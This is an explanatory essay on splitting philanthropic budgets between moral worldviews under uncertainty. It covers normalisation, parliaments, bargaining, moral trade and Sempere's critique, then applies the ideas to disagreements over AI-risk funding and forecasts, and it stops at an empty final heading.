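### Putting the views on an equal scale

Variance normalisation removes differences in stakes between two views. A funder scores the available options by each view's standards, then rescales the scores so that both sets have the same variance, which measures how widely scores are spread. The funder then picks the option with the highest expected score.

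In the 80/20 case, normalisation cancels the factor of 1,000, because multiplying every score by 1,000 only widens the spread. The funder then weighs the views by credence. With constant returns, the whole $100 million goes to the human-centred view, so normalisation does not by itself lead a funder to divide the money. With falling returns, that view gets $88 million.

Its main defect is that the result depends on which options are on the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grantmaker who has received four applications and is unsure whether animals matter. They score each application under two versions of utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise total welfare.

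| Application | Score if all animals count | Score if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Nobody should fund the rat experiments, since cash is better on both views, but including them can change which other application gets the money. Suppose the grantmaker has an 80% credence that only humans count. With only the first three applications, variance normalisation favours eradicating the disease, with an expected score of 2.34 against 2.27 for cash. Adding the rat experiments greatly widens the spread of scores on the view that counts all animals, so normalisation shrinks the other differences on that view. Cash then wins by 1.75 to 1.62.

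Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no alternative is better on one view without being worse on another. That excludes the rat experiments. But adding a serious option can still change the result, and a funder planning next year's budgets rarely has a complete list.

### A parliament of views

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a parliament of moral theories as a metaphor that seemed to "get things roughly right" but left many details open. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it into a procedure in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

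Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the decision maker's credence in it. In the 80/20 case, the human-centred view has 80 delegates and the animal-inclusive view has 20. Under ordinary majority voting, the 80 could win every vote. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. Even a small party then has a chance of getting its way, so the majority has a reason to bargain. The decision maker imagines this vote but picks the option with the most votes, which avoids the risk of a lottery choosing something that almost no delegate wanted.

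Diminishing returns give both parties a strong reason to agree on a split. For the human-centred delegates, an 80% chance of the whole $100 million does as much expected good as a certain $48 million. For the animal-inclusive delegates, a 20% chance of the whole sum does as much as a certain $0.5 million. Any split that gives the human-centred view between $48 million and $99.5 million is therefore better for both than the lottery. That range is so wide that the parliament hardly settles the size of each budget, and picking a point within it would require a theory of how the delegates bargain.

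Newberry and Ord identify a deeper problem, which is that majority preferences in the parliament can form a cycle, as they can in real voting. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A funder who compares two options at a time can keep switching between them without ever settling on one.

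Putting every decision to one enormous vote would prevent this, but no funder could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using the parliament only for decisions where it seems intuitively suitable. They also note that people have never agreed on the ideal rules for real parliaments.

### Bargaining over the money

The mathematician John Nash published a solution to bargaining problems in 1950. It measures each party's gain from an agreement against a fallback, or disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. The solution is the agreement for which the product of these gains is largest. Nash proved that only this solution meets four conditions, including that rescaling a party's scores doesn't change the solution and that no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.

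Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a weighted version to moral uncertainty. They raise each theory's gain to the power of the decision maker's credence in it. If each view in the 80/20 case values only its own budget, has constant returns and would get nothing without a deal, the quantity to maximise is

h^0.8 × a^0.2

An even split gives 50. A split of $90 million and $10 million gives 58, and one of $80 million and $20 million gives 60.6, which is the maximum. Taking the logarithm shows why:

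log(h^0.8 × a^0.2) = 0.8 × log(h) + 0.2 × log(a)

A maximiser of expected value with equal stakes and logarithmic returns would maximise this same expression, so the solution is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a general version for two theories and two basic options. If the fallback is the worst result for each theory, the solution matches a lottery that gives each theory full control with a probability equal to its credence.

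The two derivations rest on different assumptions. In the expected-value argument, the logarithm describes how returns fall, so new evidence about returns would change the budgets. In the bargaining argument, the logarithm comes from how the funder combines the views, even when each view has constant returns. The stakes also don't affect the bargaining split. Counting each dollar for hens 1,000 times over would multiply the product by about 4 whatever the split, so the best split would stay the same. For a funder who doubts that people and hens have a common unit, the bargaining argument is the stronger case for dividing money by credence.

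The split depends, however, on the fallback if bargaining fails. Real negotiators have one, such as a strike or a war, but a funder's worldviews do not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available result, a lottery or doing nothing as the fallback, and find none of them clearly right. With constant returns, either of the first two leads to the 80/20 split. With falling returns, the lottery leads to about $92.5 million for the human-centred view and $7.5 million for the animal-inclusive view. This is because the lottery would give the human-centred view an 80% chance of the whole budget, while the animal-inclusive view gains so much from its first few million dollars that it would accept little more.

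Attitudes to risk can distort the shares too. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers a donor with a 60% credence in a view that favours global health and a 40% credence in one that favours future generations. The health view is risk-averse. By its standards, a guaranteed 36% of the money is as good as a 60% chance of all of it. If the fallback is a lottery, the bargaining solution gives health only about half of the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a moral view should get less money for being risk-averse.

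Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a further objection to their own proposal. With constant returns, the bargaining solution ranks giving 80% of the money to one cause equally with giving that cause an 80% chance of receiving all of it. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a weighted coin.

Their other objection is that results depend on how one groups decisions. Jenny is evenly torn between two theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to local homeless people or to work on reducing extinction risk. The donation matters most on one theory, and the killing on the other. If she considers the choices separately, the bargaining solution is to toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, it is to fund work on reducing extinction risk and refrain from killing, which is nearly ideal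 on both theories. By the same reasoning, a foundation could divide its money differently if it set budgets one programme at a time rather than all at once.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded from these objections that bargaining was inferior to at least one form of expected-value maximisation. They left the question open in the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024).

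### Treating shares as property

With separate budgets, a natural fallback is for each view's representative to spend their own share if they can't all agree on something better. Lloyd builds a theory around this idea, in which each moral theory has an agent who owns a share of the decision maker's resources proportional to the credence in that theory, and who may spend or trade it. In the 80/20 case, the human-centred agent owns $80 million and the animal-inclusive agent owns $20 million. Neither can gain by trading, so each spends the money on their own cause. A view's caution doesn't reduce its agent's share, because the agent owns it outright.

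Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a similar model, which they call the Moral Marketplace. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* also explores negotiation between agents who receive resources in proportion to credence.

Lloyd extends the theory to indivisible resources by using a lottery. Each agent gets tickets in proportion to credence, and the winner decides how to use the resource. If a funder had to spend the $100 million as one grant, the human-centred agent would have an 80% chance of choosing it. With 100 grants of $1 million and a separate lottery for each, the human-centred agent would choose about 80. As the grants get smaller, the result approaches the proportional split.

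A fair criticism of the property model is that it assumes what it needs to prove, because the agents own shares proportional to credence from the start. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's theory, by contrast, credence determines bargaining strength, and proportional shares follow only in certain cases. Lloyd justifies the proportional starting shares by analogy with markets, where free trade from a fair initial distribution leads to a result that nobody can improve for everyone. But the analogy doesn't establish that credence is the fair basis for ownership. The model is more useful as a precise account of what a funder commits to by setting up budgets than as an independent argument for their size.

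Another objection is that the model's budgets don't depend on the stakes. If the funder came to believe that hens matter 100 times as much as the animal-inclusive view had implied, but kept the same 20% credence in that view, its budget would stay at $20 million. Lloyd replies that stakes can't be compared between moral theories. He compares two forms of utilitarianism, one that values total happiness and one that values average happiness. Suppose a change raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halves average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts for as much on one theory as a unit of average happiness does on the other, the change matters 12 billion times as much on the total view. Other exchange rates produce equally implausible results in other cases.

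The reply is persuasive for theories that value different kinds of things, but weaker when two views share an aim and disagree about facts. Two people who both want to prevent a pandemic can compare their estimates in lives saved, and a rule that ignores those estimates discards useful information.

### What Open Philanthropy planned to do

Open Philanthropy did not choose a single rule in 2018. Karnofsky planned to have staff write down their credences and preferred budgets, discuss their differences and perhaps collect the figures in a spreadsheet with the median for each worldview. He compared this to GiveWell's method for estimating cost-effectiveness.

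The 10% for "straightforward charity" is an example of a budget based on judgement alone. Karnofsky wanted the share to be large enough to demonstrate a serious and costly commitment to helping people in uncontroversial ways. He thought less than 1% was clearly too small, and more than 50% clearly too large if other grants seemed likely to do far more good. He admitted he still had no fully satisfying explanation of why the share mattered, although the others on Open Philanthropy's board shared his intuition.

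Staff then split the 10% into a fixed 5% of each year's giving and 5% of all available capital, which GiveWell could spend quickly or slowly. After some adjustments, this came to $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017. Karnofsky also wanted budgets to change gradually, over several years if necessary, because specialist staff and the organisations they fund need to plan.

### What counts as one worldview?

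Every rule needs a list of worldviews, and the result of splitting the money equally depends heavily on how the funder draws up that list. Suppose the animal-inclusive view divides into one version that counts only birds and mammals and another that also counts fish. With three equal shares, the human-centred budget falls from $50 million to $33 million and the total for animals rises from $50 million to $67 million, although the funder's beliefs haven't changed.

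Open Philanthropy's own list could have caused this problem. Karnofsky described two choices, long-termist or near-termist and human-centred or animal-inclusive, which produce four combinations. He thought the two long-termist combinations would fund nearly the same things, so he merged them. If each worldview had received an equal share, the merger would have cut long-termist giving from half of the money to a third.

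Funding only the most credible view has the same weakness. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in egoism. If the 90% is spread evenly over ten versions of utilitarianism, each has 9%, and egoism becomes the most credible view.

Rules based on credence are much less sensitive to how views are divided. If the 20% credence in the animal-inclusive view is split into 12% and 8%, the two parts still get $20 million in total. Their total share also stays the same in the simple bargaining case and in a parliament, where they still have 20 delegates. But the total does change under some rules that use credence. With equal stakes and diminishing returns, maximising expected value would give the undivided animal-inclusive view 12% of the money. If its two versions supported different causes, they would get about 9% between them.

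People also have to choose their credences, and how they list the options may influence that choice. Lloyd describes how savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings in bonds, while similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths in stocks. He accepts that this is irrational, but finds the intuition for dividing money between moral theories much more robust on reflection. Even so, staff who fill in a spreadsheet with three rows for animals and one for people might well give animals too much weight.

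### Did Open Philanthropy draw up the wrong list?

In 2024 Yetter Chappell argued that Open Philanthropy's worldviews did not justify its grants. The usual list of worldviews separates them by whether they count animals and whether they focus on the near term. He thinks neither question is very uncertain, because it is hard to defend ignoring animals just because of their species, or future people just because they don't exist yet. Someone who agrees will have little credence in a near-termist, human-centric worldview, so dividing the money by credence will leave little for global health.

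Yetter Chappell wanted to keep funding global health, so he proposed a different list:

- **Pure suffering reduction**, which would mostly support animal welfare.
- **Reliable global capacity growth**, which would support global health and development because healthy people contribute to the world in ways that last.
- **High-impact long shots**, which would include work to prevent human extinction.

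The important disagreements on this list are about how far to trust speculative expected value calculations and how much people's lives benefit others. Yetter Chappell thinks it is much more reasonable to be uncertain about these largely empirical questions. Karnofsky had already raised the first one.

The new list would also move some causes to different budgets. Anaesthesia for human fetuses would compete with animal welfare, since its purpose is to prevent suffering. End-of-life care would have to meet the same standard.

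Yetter Chappell described the proposal as radical in theory but conservative in practice. One reader disagreed that it was conservative in practice, arguing that a funder who cared about global capacity would help the people likely to contribute most, which might mean ending programmes for those in extreme poverty. The reader added that such a funder would spend more on education, and would either pay less attention to infant deaths or start trying to raise birth rates. Yetter Chappell answered that helping people in poor countries is so much cheaper that it would probably still come first, and that preventing infant deaths is a cheap way to increase human capacity. Another reader doubted this last point, because a society with few resources might achieve more by feeding and educating fewer children well.

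Another criticism was that the list omits the main reason people give to global health, which is that they value saving human lives for its own sake. Yetter Chappell saw no principled reason to separate that from improving lives. One reader suggested that coherence might not matter much if the categories helped donors find causes they cared about. Yetter Chappell agreed that this could be a good way to advise donors, but not a way for a foundation to decide how to use its own money wisely.

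## Do separate budgets waste money?

A funder can waste money by keeping each budget fixed after deciding its size. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere (2023) objected to the simplest form of the practice, in which each cause gets a set sum every year. He argued that fixed sums make a funder value the same two goods at different rates in different years, so the funder could get more of both by moving some money.

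### One pair of goods, two exchange rates

Sempere calls the two goods greens and reds. A green could be a year of healthy human life, and a red a small cut in the risk of extinction. The funder pays for the best grants in each cause until that cause's budget runs out. For simplicity, suppose all grants near the cut-off cost the same.

In the first year, the last green grant funded produces 10 greens, while the best unfunded red grant would have produced 2 reds, so the funder has acted as if 10 greens are worth more than 2 reds. The last red grant funded produces 3 reds, while the best unfunded green grant would have produced 5 greens, so the funder has also acted as if 3 reds are worth more than 5 greens. Together, these choices imply that one green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds.

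In the second year the green cause has worse opportunities and the red cause has better ones, but the budgets stay the same. Sempere gave no figures for that year, so the ones in the table are only illustrative.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last green grant funded | 10 greens | 4 greens |
| Best green grant not funded | 5 greens | 2 greens |
| Last red grant funded | 3 reds | 8 reds |
| Best red grant not funded | 2 reds | 6 reds |
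| Implied value of one green | 0.2 to 0.6 reds | 1.5 to 4 reds |

Moving the price of one grant from red to green in the first year would have meant 3 fewer reds and 5 more greens. Moving the same sum back in the second year would have meant 4 fewer greens and 6 more reds. Each cause would still have spent its full two-year budget, and the funder would have ended up with 1 more green and 3 more reds, which is a Pareto improvement because both causes gain.

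The swap works because the two ranges in the bottom row don't overlap. If the second year's choices had put the value of a green between 0.5 and 1 red, a funder who valued it at 0.55 reds could have made every decision in both years, and there would have been nothing to gain from a swap. The same waste can occur within a single year, for instance if a foundation has offices in two countries and requires each to split its money equally between the same two causes.

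The gain is clear without deciding how many reds a green is worth, so a funder can't dismiss the objection by saying that the two goods can't be measured on a common scale.

How much fixed budgets waste depends on how fast returns fall as spending rises. Suppose two causes each get $10 million a year for two years, and each has one good year, when any given sum does twice as much good as in the other year. Their good years don't coincide, so they can swap money. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the best plan is to spend about $14.6 million on each cause in its good year and $5.4 million in its bad one, which achieves only 2.4% more than spending evenly. If ten times the money does about eight times the good, the best plan is to spend nearly everything in the good year, and the gain is 24%. Fixed budgets waste least where returns fall quickly, which is also where the case for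 spreading money is strongest.

### Whose values have to be consistent?

In the comments on Sempere's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo denied that the inconsistency was a problem. He sees worldview diversification as a way to combine the preferences of several agents, and a group's decisions need not look like those of one person with one set of values. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), Ngo had already argued that merging everything into one coherent worldview is very difficult in complex domains. He suggested taking each worldview's advice about what to do instead of averaging their credences.

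Sempere answered that Open Philanthropy had a sole funder, who would surely not want to miss out on improvements. (The funder, Good Ventures, belongs to a couple.) Ngo replied that one person can hold several worldviews. He said that if someone asked him how much he valued different outcomes, his own thinking would look a lot like worldview diversification.

Sempere's preferred solution is to estimate how much the funder values each good and then even out the returns across causes and years. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, objected that this assumes away the hard part, which is choosing a common scale for different moral theories. Sempere compared the task to estimating a probability. St Jules replied that precise probabilities are hard to justify for similar reasons.

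These are good reasons for a funder not to adopt a single exchange rate, but the greens and reds are still lost. Two people with completely different values would still accept a swap that gave each more of what they wanted. Sempere himself said he would expect the worldviews to trade if they really were like separate agents.

St Jules had a stronger answer to Sempere's example of a world in which only one animal, a koala, is left alive. In that world, a funder with a fixed budget for animals would spend it all on the koala, even though the money could do far more for people. St Jules replied that budgets should belong to worldviews, not causes. A worldview that counts animals usually counts people too, so whoever managed its budget would spend it on people instead. Open Philanthropy had a bucket for an animal-inclusive worldview but none for animals alone, and Sempere conceded the point.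 Defining budgets this way removes the most absurd results, but it doesn't rule out profitable swaps between a human-centred budget and an animal-inclusive one.

### Saving, borrowing and trading

Ngo also pointed out that the same waste occurs under a single worldview if its budget is the same every year. His solution was to let each worldview's manager save money for later years or borrow against future budgets. In the example, the manager of the red budget could save the price of one grant in the first year, giving up 3 reds, and gain 6 in the second. The manager of the green budget could borrow that sum, gain 5 greens at once and give up 4 when repaying it. The result is the same as Sempere's swap, so in this case the yearly limit causes the waste.

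Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan was more flexible than the model Sempere criticised, because it let staff hold money back when a grant fell short of their bucket's benchmark. Sempere acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's real system was probably more sophisticated than his model. But saving can't help the foundation with two offices, because its problem arises within a single year.

Flexible budgets have drawbacks too. Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, argued that animal welfare organisations would struggle to survive if their funding went from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million in successive years. Open Philanthropy argued for stable budgets in 2018 partly because the specialist who understands a grant often knows little about other causes, which makes it impractical to compare every grant with every alternative. Sempere suggested rebalancing every few years, or treating money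 already promised to organisations separately from the rest. That would keep much of the gain from flexibility when good opportunities last for several years, but not when they come and go within a year.

Tadepalli also doubted that the value of the last dollar could stay constant when total funding rises and falls. When funding is low, funders have to turn down better grants in every cause than they otherwise would. This is a weaker objection, because Sempere's argument depends on the ratio of the last dollar's value in one cause to its value in another. If a funding cut doubles that value in two causes, the ratio stays the same and there is no reason to trade between them.

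Ngo favoured trade between worldviews but warned about loans. AI risk staff might become more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the farm animal budget, promising to repay the money once they were less worried. If the animal budget lent them $5 million a year for ten years and they never became less worried, it would lose $50 million. Yet a separate budget exists partly to protect animal welfare in case the people worried about AI are completely wrong. Ngo suggested that the AI risk staff could make concrete predictions about what would raise or lower their concern, but thought this would take a lot of new intellectual work.

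Sempere found it unappealing to refuse such loans. As the estimated danger from AI grows, a funder with fixed budgets gives up more protection against it for each bit of help to animals. Whether the funder should allow loans depends on how far it trusts the estimate. Refusing to lend gives up a lot of protection if the alarm follows from evidence that the animal staff would also accept, but the limit works as intended if the alarm follows from arguments that only the AI staff find convincing.

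Sempere admitted that trade would probably fix the flaw he had found, but he called such solutions "hacks" and suspected a deeper problem. One of his complaints was that negotiated exchange rates are "dangling", meaning they depend on arbitrary things such as who bargains hardest. In the example, both sides gain if green pays back between $0.50 and $1.25 in the second year for each dollar red lends in the first. The benefit goes entirely to green at $0.50 and entirely to red at $1.25.

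Ngo didn't think this was unprincipled. If someone multiplies all their scores by ten, their preferences don't change, so you can't tell from the scores alone whose gains are bigger. People with conflicting preferences therefore often vote instead of adding up scores. This is a fair defence of bargaining between views that have no common unit, but not of bargaining between budgets that share an aim.

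Sempere's other complaint was that a funder can't find good trades without estimating what grants in different causes would achieve. Separate budgets are attractive partly because they spare staff that work. He thought such estimates were fairly advanced in global health, at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for the long-term future. In a footnote to the original version of *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, he guessed that better estimates would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions.

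A simple trade needs less information than this suggests. The red manager has to know that the same money would produce 6 reds next year instead of 3 this year, and the green manager has to make a similar comparison in greens. But when estimates of extinction risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, nobody can reliably tell 3 reds from 6. Sempere's objection is decisive against fixed yearly sums where staff can measure results well. It is much weaker against budgets whose managers can save, lend and trade. In the most speculative causes, a funder may be unable to find the waste.

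### Budgets that cancel each other out

The waste is easier to see when two budgets pay for opposite things. Suppose a government is considering subsidies for large egg farms. A foundation's human-centred budget spends $1 million campaigning for the subsidies, because cheap eggs would improve children's diets. Its animal-inclusive budget spends $1 million campaigning against them, because the hens would live in cages. The campaigns are equally effective, so they cancel each other out.

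Both managers also see some value in a programme that serves lentils in schools, which would feed children without caging hens. Each manager, by their own standards, gives 100 points to a campaign that moves the law in the right direction, minus 100 to one that moves it in the wrong direction, and 30 to $1 million for school meals.

| | Human-centred score | Animal-inclusive score |
|---|---|---|
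| Both campaign | 0 | 0 |
| Only the human-centred budget campaigns; the other funds meals | 130 | −70 |
| Only the animal-inclusive budget campaigns; the other funds meals | −70 | 130 |
| Both fund meals | 60 | 60 |

Each manager does better by campaigning, whatever the other does, so if they decide separately they will both campaign and score nothing. If they agree to put the whole $2 million into school meals, each gains 60 points by their own standards.

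Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes how people can trade because they have different moral views, and not only, as is usual, because they have different tastes or needs. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. They realise that the donations would offset each other, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

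The planned donations don't have to match. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could redirect $1,000 each, and he could still give $9,000 to gun control. The two sides also don't have to agree about which campaign is more effective. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each expects the two $1,000 donations together to do as much good as $500 for their own side. Both would still prefer to redirect the money if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

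The same reasoning gives a rule for less direct conflicts. Suppose two budgets are the same size and returns are constant. If the other side's spending undoes a fraction *d* of the good that a manager's own spending does, the manager should accept a shared project when

value of the shared project per dollar > (1 − d)/2 × value of the manager's own project per dollar

If the two sides' favourite projects don't conflict, *d* is 0, and the shared project must be more than half as good as each side's favourite. If *d* is one half, the threshold falls to a quarter, which is Ord's figure. If the favourites cancel out completely, *d* is 1, and any useful shared project is good enough.

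### Funding AI companies' safety teams and their opponents

A funder of AI safety could face a milder version of this conflict. One budget might be based on the view that AI companies can learn to build powerful AI safely, and pay $1 million towards a safety team inside one of them. The other might be based on the view that the companies have to stop, and pay $1 million for a campaign to ban training more powerful models. The campaigners may worry that the safety team reassures regulators and makes the company's products easier to sell. The team's supporters may worry that the campaign will make companies less willing to work with outsiders.

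These grants don't cancel out completely. A safety team could help the campaign by discovering a danger, and the threat of a ban could make the company take the team more seriously. Suppose the campaigners think the team undoes a fifth of their progress, and the team's supporters think the campaign undoes a tenth of theirs. By the rule above, a shared project, such as independent testing of AI models, would have to be more than 40% as good as the campaign by the campaigners' standards and more than 45% as good as the safety team by its supporters' standards, and there may be no such project.

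Changing the terms of the grants could be cheaper. The first budget could fund safety teams only at companies that publicly support legal limits on AI, and the campaign could exempt safety research from the ban it demands. In another of Ord's examples, two friends likewise each make a small sacrifice for something the other values highly. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally, while Victoria cares most about animals. He becomes a vegetarian, and in return she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty.

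The experience of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn suggests that AI companies may not accept such terms easily. According to Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*, he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care" and steer AI towards safety. He later said the plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other AI companies he had funded didn't sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute, which he also co-founded, had organised the letter.

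Tallinn has continued to fund different approaches. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names him as a backer of a research fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also supported. The companies' forum now runs that fund. These two commitments can help each other, because a government needs good safety tests to enforce limits on AI. Investing in AI companies while campaigning to restrict them is closer to a real conflict, since the companies can use the capital to build more powerful systems whatever the investor intended.

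One side may also have too little money to cancel out much of the other's spending. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, describes grassroots groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded one such group and so has some stake in the question. But if the claim is right, most of the money for technical work is not offset by an opposing campaign, and a swap could redirect only a small part of it.

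### Why a good trade may not happen

To make a deal, each side must be able to judge the other's projects by its own standards. A campaigner who can't tell whether a company's safety team makes AI safer or just speeds up its development doesn't know what to offer for a change in the team's funding. Some people also have moral rules they won't break whatever they are offered, such as a rule against giving money to an AI company. And without a common measure, the two sides have no obvious way to share the gains from a deal. Ord notes that they could lose a considerable part of those gains in the negotiation.

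Someone must also have the authority to make the deal. A foundation usually hires staff to run programmes, and an animal welfare expert may have no right to lend the programme's money to another cause. The foundation's owners could arrange the deal themselves, but they would have to decide how much each side deserves. If they do that for every grant, they are close to using a blended estimate.

Separate donors have even more trouble agreeing to stop spending against each other. Before the 2026 elections in the United States, Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. That article and Curi (2026), *AI safety money floods into political races*, both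 report that funds favouring AI safety had also become a major force by October. In principle, the two sides could have sent matching sums to a charity they all liked instead. But nobody could speak for all the donors on either side, and their bargaining positions kept changing. Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the latest quarter, so its opponents had less reason to accept a truce than when the fund started.

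In 2012 a website called Repledge tried to arrange such swaps between Republican and Democratic donors. It planned to send equal amounts from each side to charity and pass on only the surplus to the party that had raised more. The site closed before any trades took place. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, but the commissioners split 3–3.

Even willing partners need to trust each other. Ord distinguishes trust that the other side will keep its promise from trust that it wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. The first kind is easy within a single foundation, which can check its own payments. The second is harder, because a manager may offer to drop a campaign they were about to drop anyway. *Counterfactual Trust*, a blog post about moral trade, adds that money for a compromise charity can free up other donors' money. If the school meals programme would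 have raised $2 million from other donors, those donors may now spend it on something that one of the managers opposes.

The possibility of trade can also encourage threats. Ord imagines someone who doesn't care about animals and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. Similarly, a manager with no interest in egg subsidies could announce a $1 million campaign for them. The animal-inclusive manager would think this campaign does as much harm as $1 million of their own campaigning does good, so they might pay almost $1 million to prevent it. Ord expects people to stop making offers if they come to believe the offers do more harm than good, which limits the damage but also loses the benefits of honest trades. A foundation can do better by judging each deal against what its managers would have funded if they couldn't bargain, and by refusing to fund campaigns whose only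 purpose is to extract a concession.

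## Can rival models of AI risk simply be averaged?

The best argument for separate budgets, that some worldviews have no common unit of value, doesn't seem to apply to most disputes about AI risk. People who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe usually agree that one would be terrible, so they can measure any grant by how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. A funder who is unsure which model of AI risk is right could average the models' estimates for each grant, weighted by its credence in each model.

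*Why They Disagree* (2025) supports the idea that these disputes are mostly about facts. The study mapped the arguments about existential risk, jobs and human relationships that prominent optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast. The two sides differed mainly in their predictions and causal beliefs, not their moral values. The study covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the ones that convinced them.

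In his 2018 post, Karnofsky did not settle how far to treat worldviews as agents with different goals and how far to treat them as empirical beliefs with probabilities. But he accepted a blended estimate for the factual question of whether animals are conscious, and by that standard a funder should also use one for most questions about AI risk. Anyone who wants separate budgets has to show that averaging fails for some other reason, or that the disputes involve values.

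### How far informed people disagree

Whether to average rival models would hardly matter if people with the same information ended up agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring the two sides together in April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. It found the worried group, all experts in the subject, through the wider effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, and the other two were subject experts.

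For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median worried participant.

| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
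| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Date when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Both groups barely changed their views, and many participants did not attribute their own changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also thought powerful AI was very likely to arrive this century, but they disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

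This kind of result is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in similar projects whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites doubts about how far the theorem applies to real disputes, especially because people rarely share the same priors. The two groups in the 2023 study started from different places: the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group began from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

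The institute has since set up a larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little earlier work had systematically mapped the full range of views among experts and the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These medians don't show how widely the experts' answers ranged, but their written comments show that they disagreed partly because some expected smaller disasters to lead to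 protective rules before so many people could die.

A funder has to be careful when inferring credences from surveys like these. In an early round, panellists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented their answers as ordinary probabilities. It corrected this after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

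### "Normal technology" against AI 2027

A more public dispute began in April 2025. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society profoundly but gradually, because businesses and institutions are slow to adopt new technology. That month the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people.

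In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project described its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor as "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI can't do no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had hardly discussed self-improvement because it isn't a crux for them. They think the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design wouldn't remove them.

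Members of both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none, and they wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed "wildly" about the long run.

The debate continued in November 2026 with Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, which breaks the belief in imminent superintelligence into claims about self-improvement, superhuman ability and rapid social change. Williams points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and scale. A funder might be confident about the direction but much less confident about the speed, so a single credence in "the AI 2027 view" may be too crude to guide its grants.

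### Averaging the right quantity

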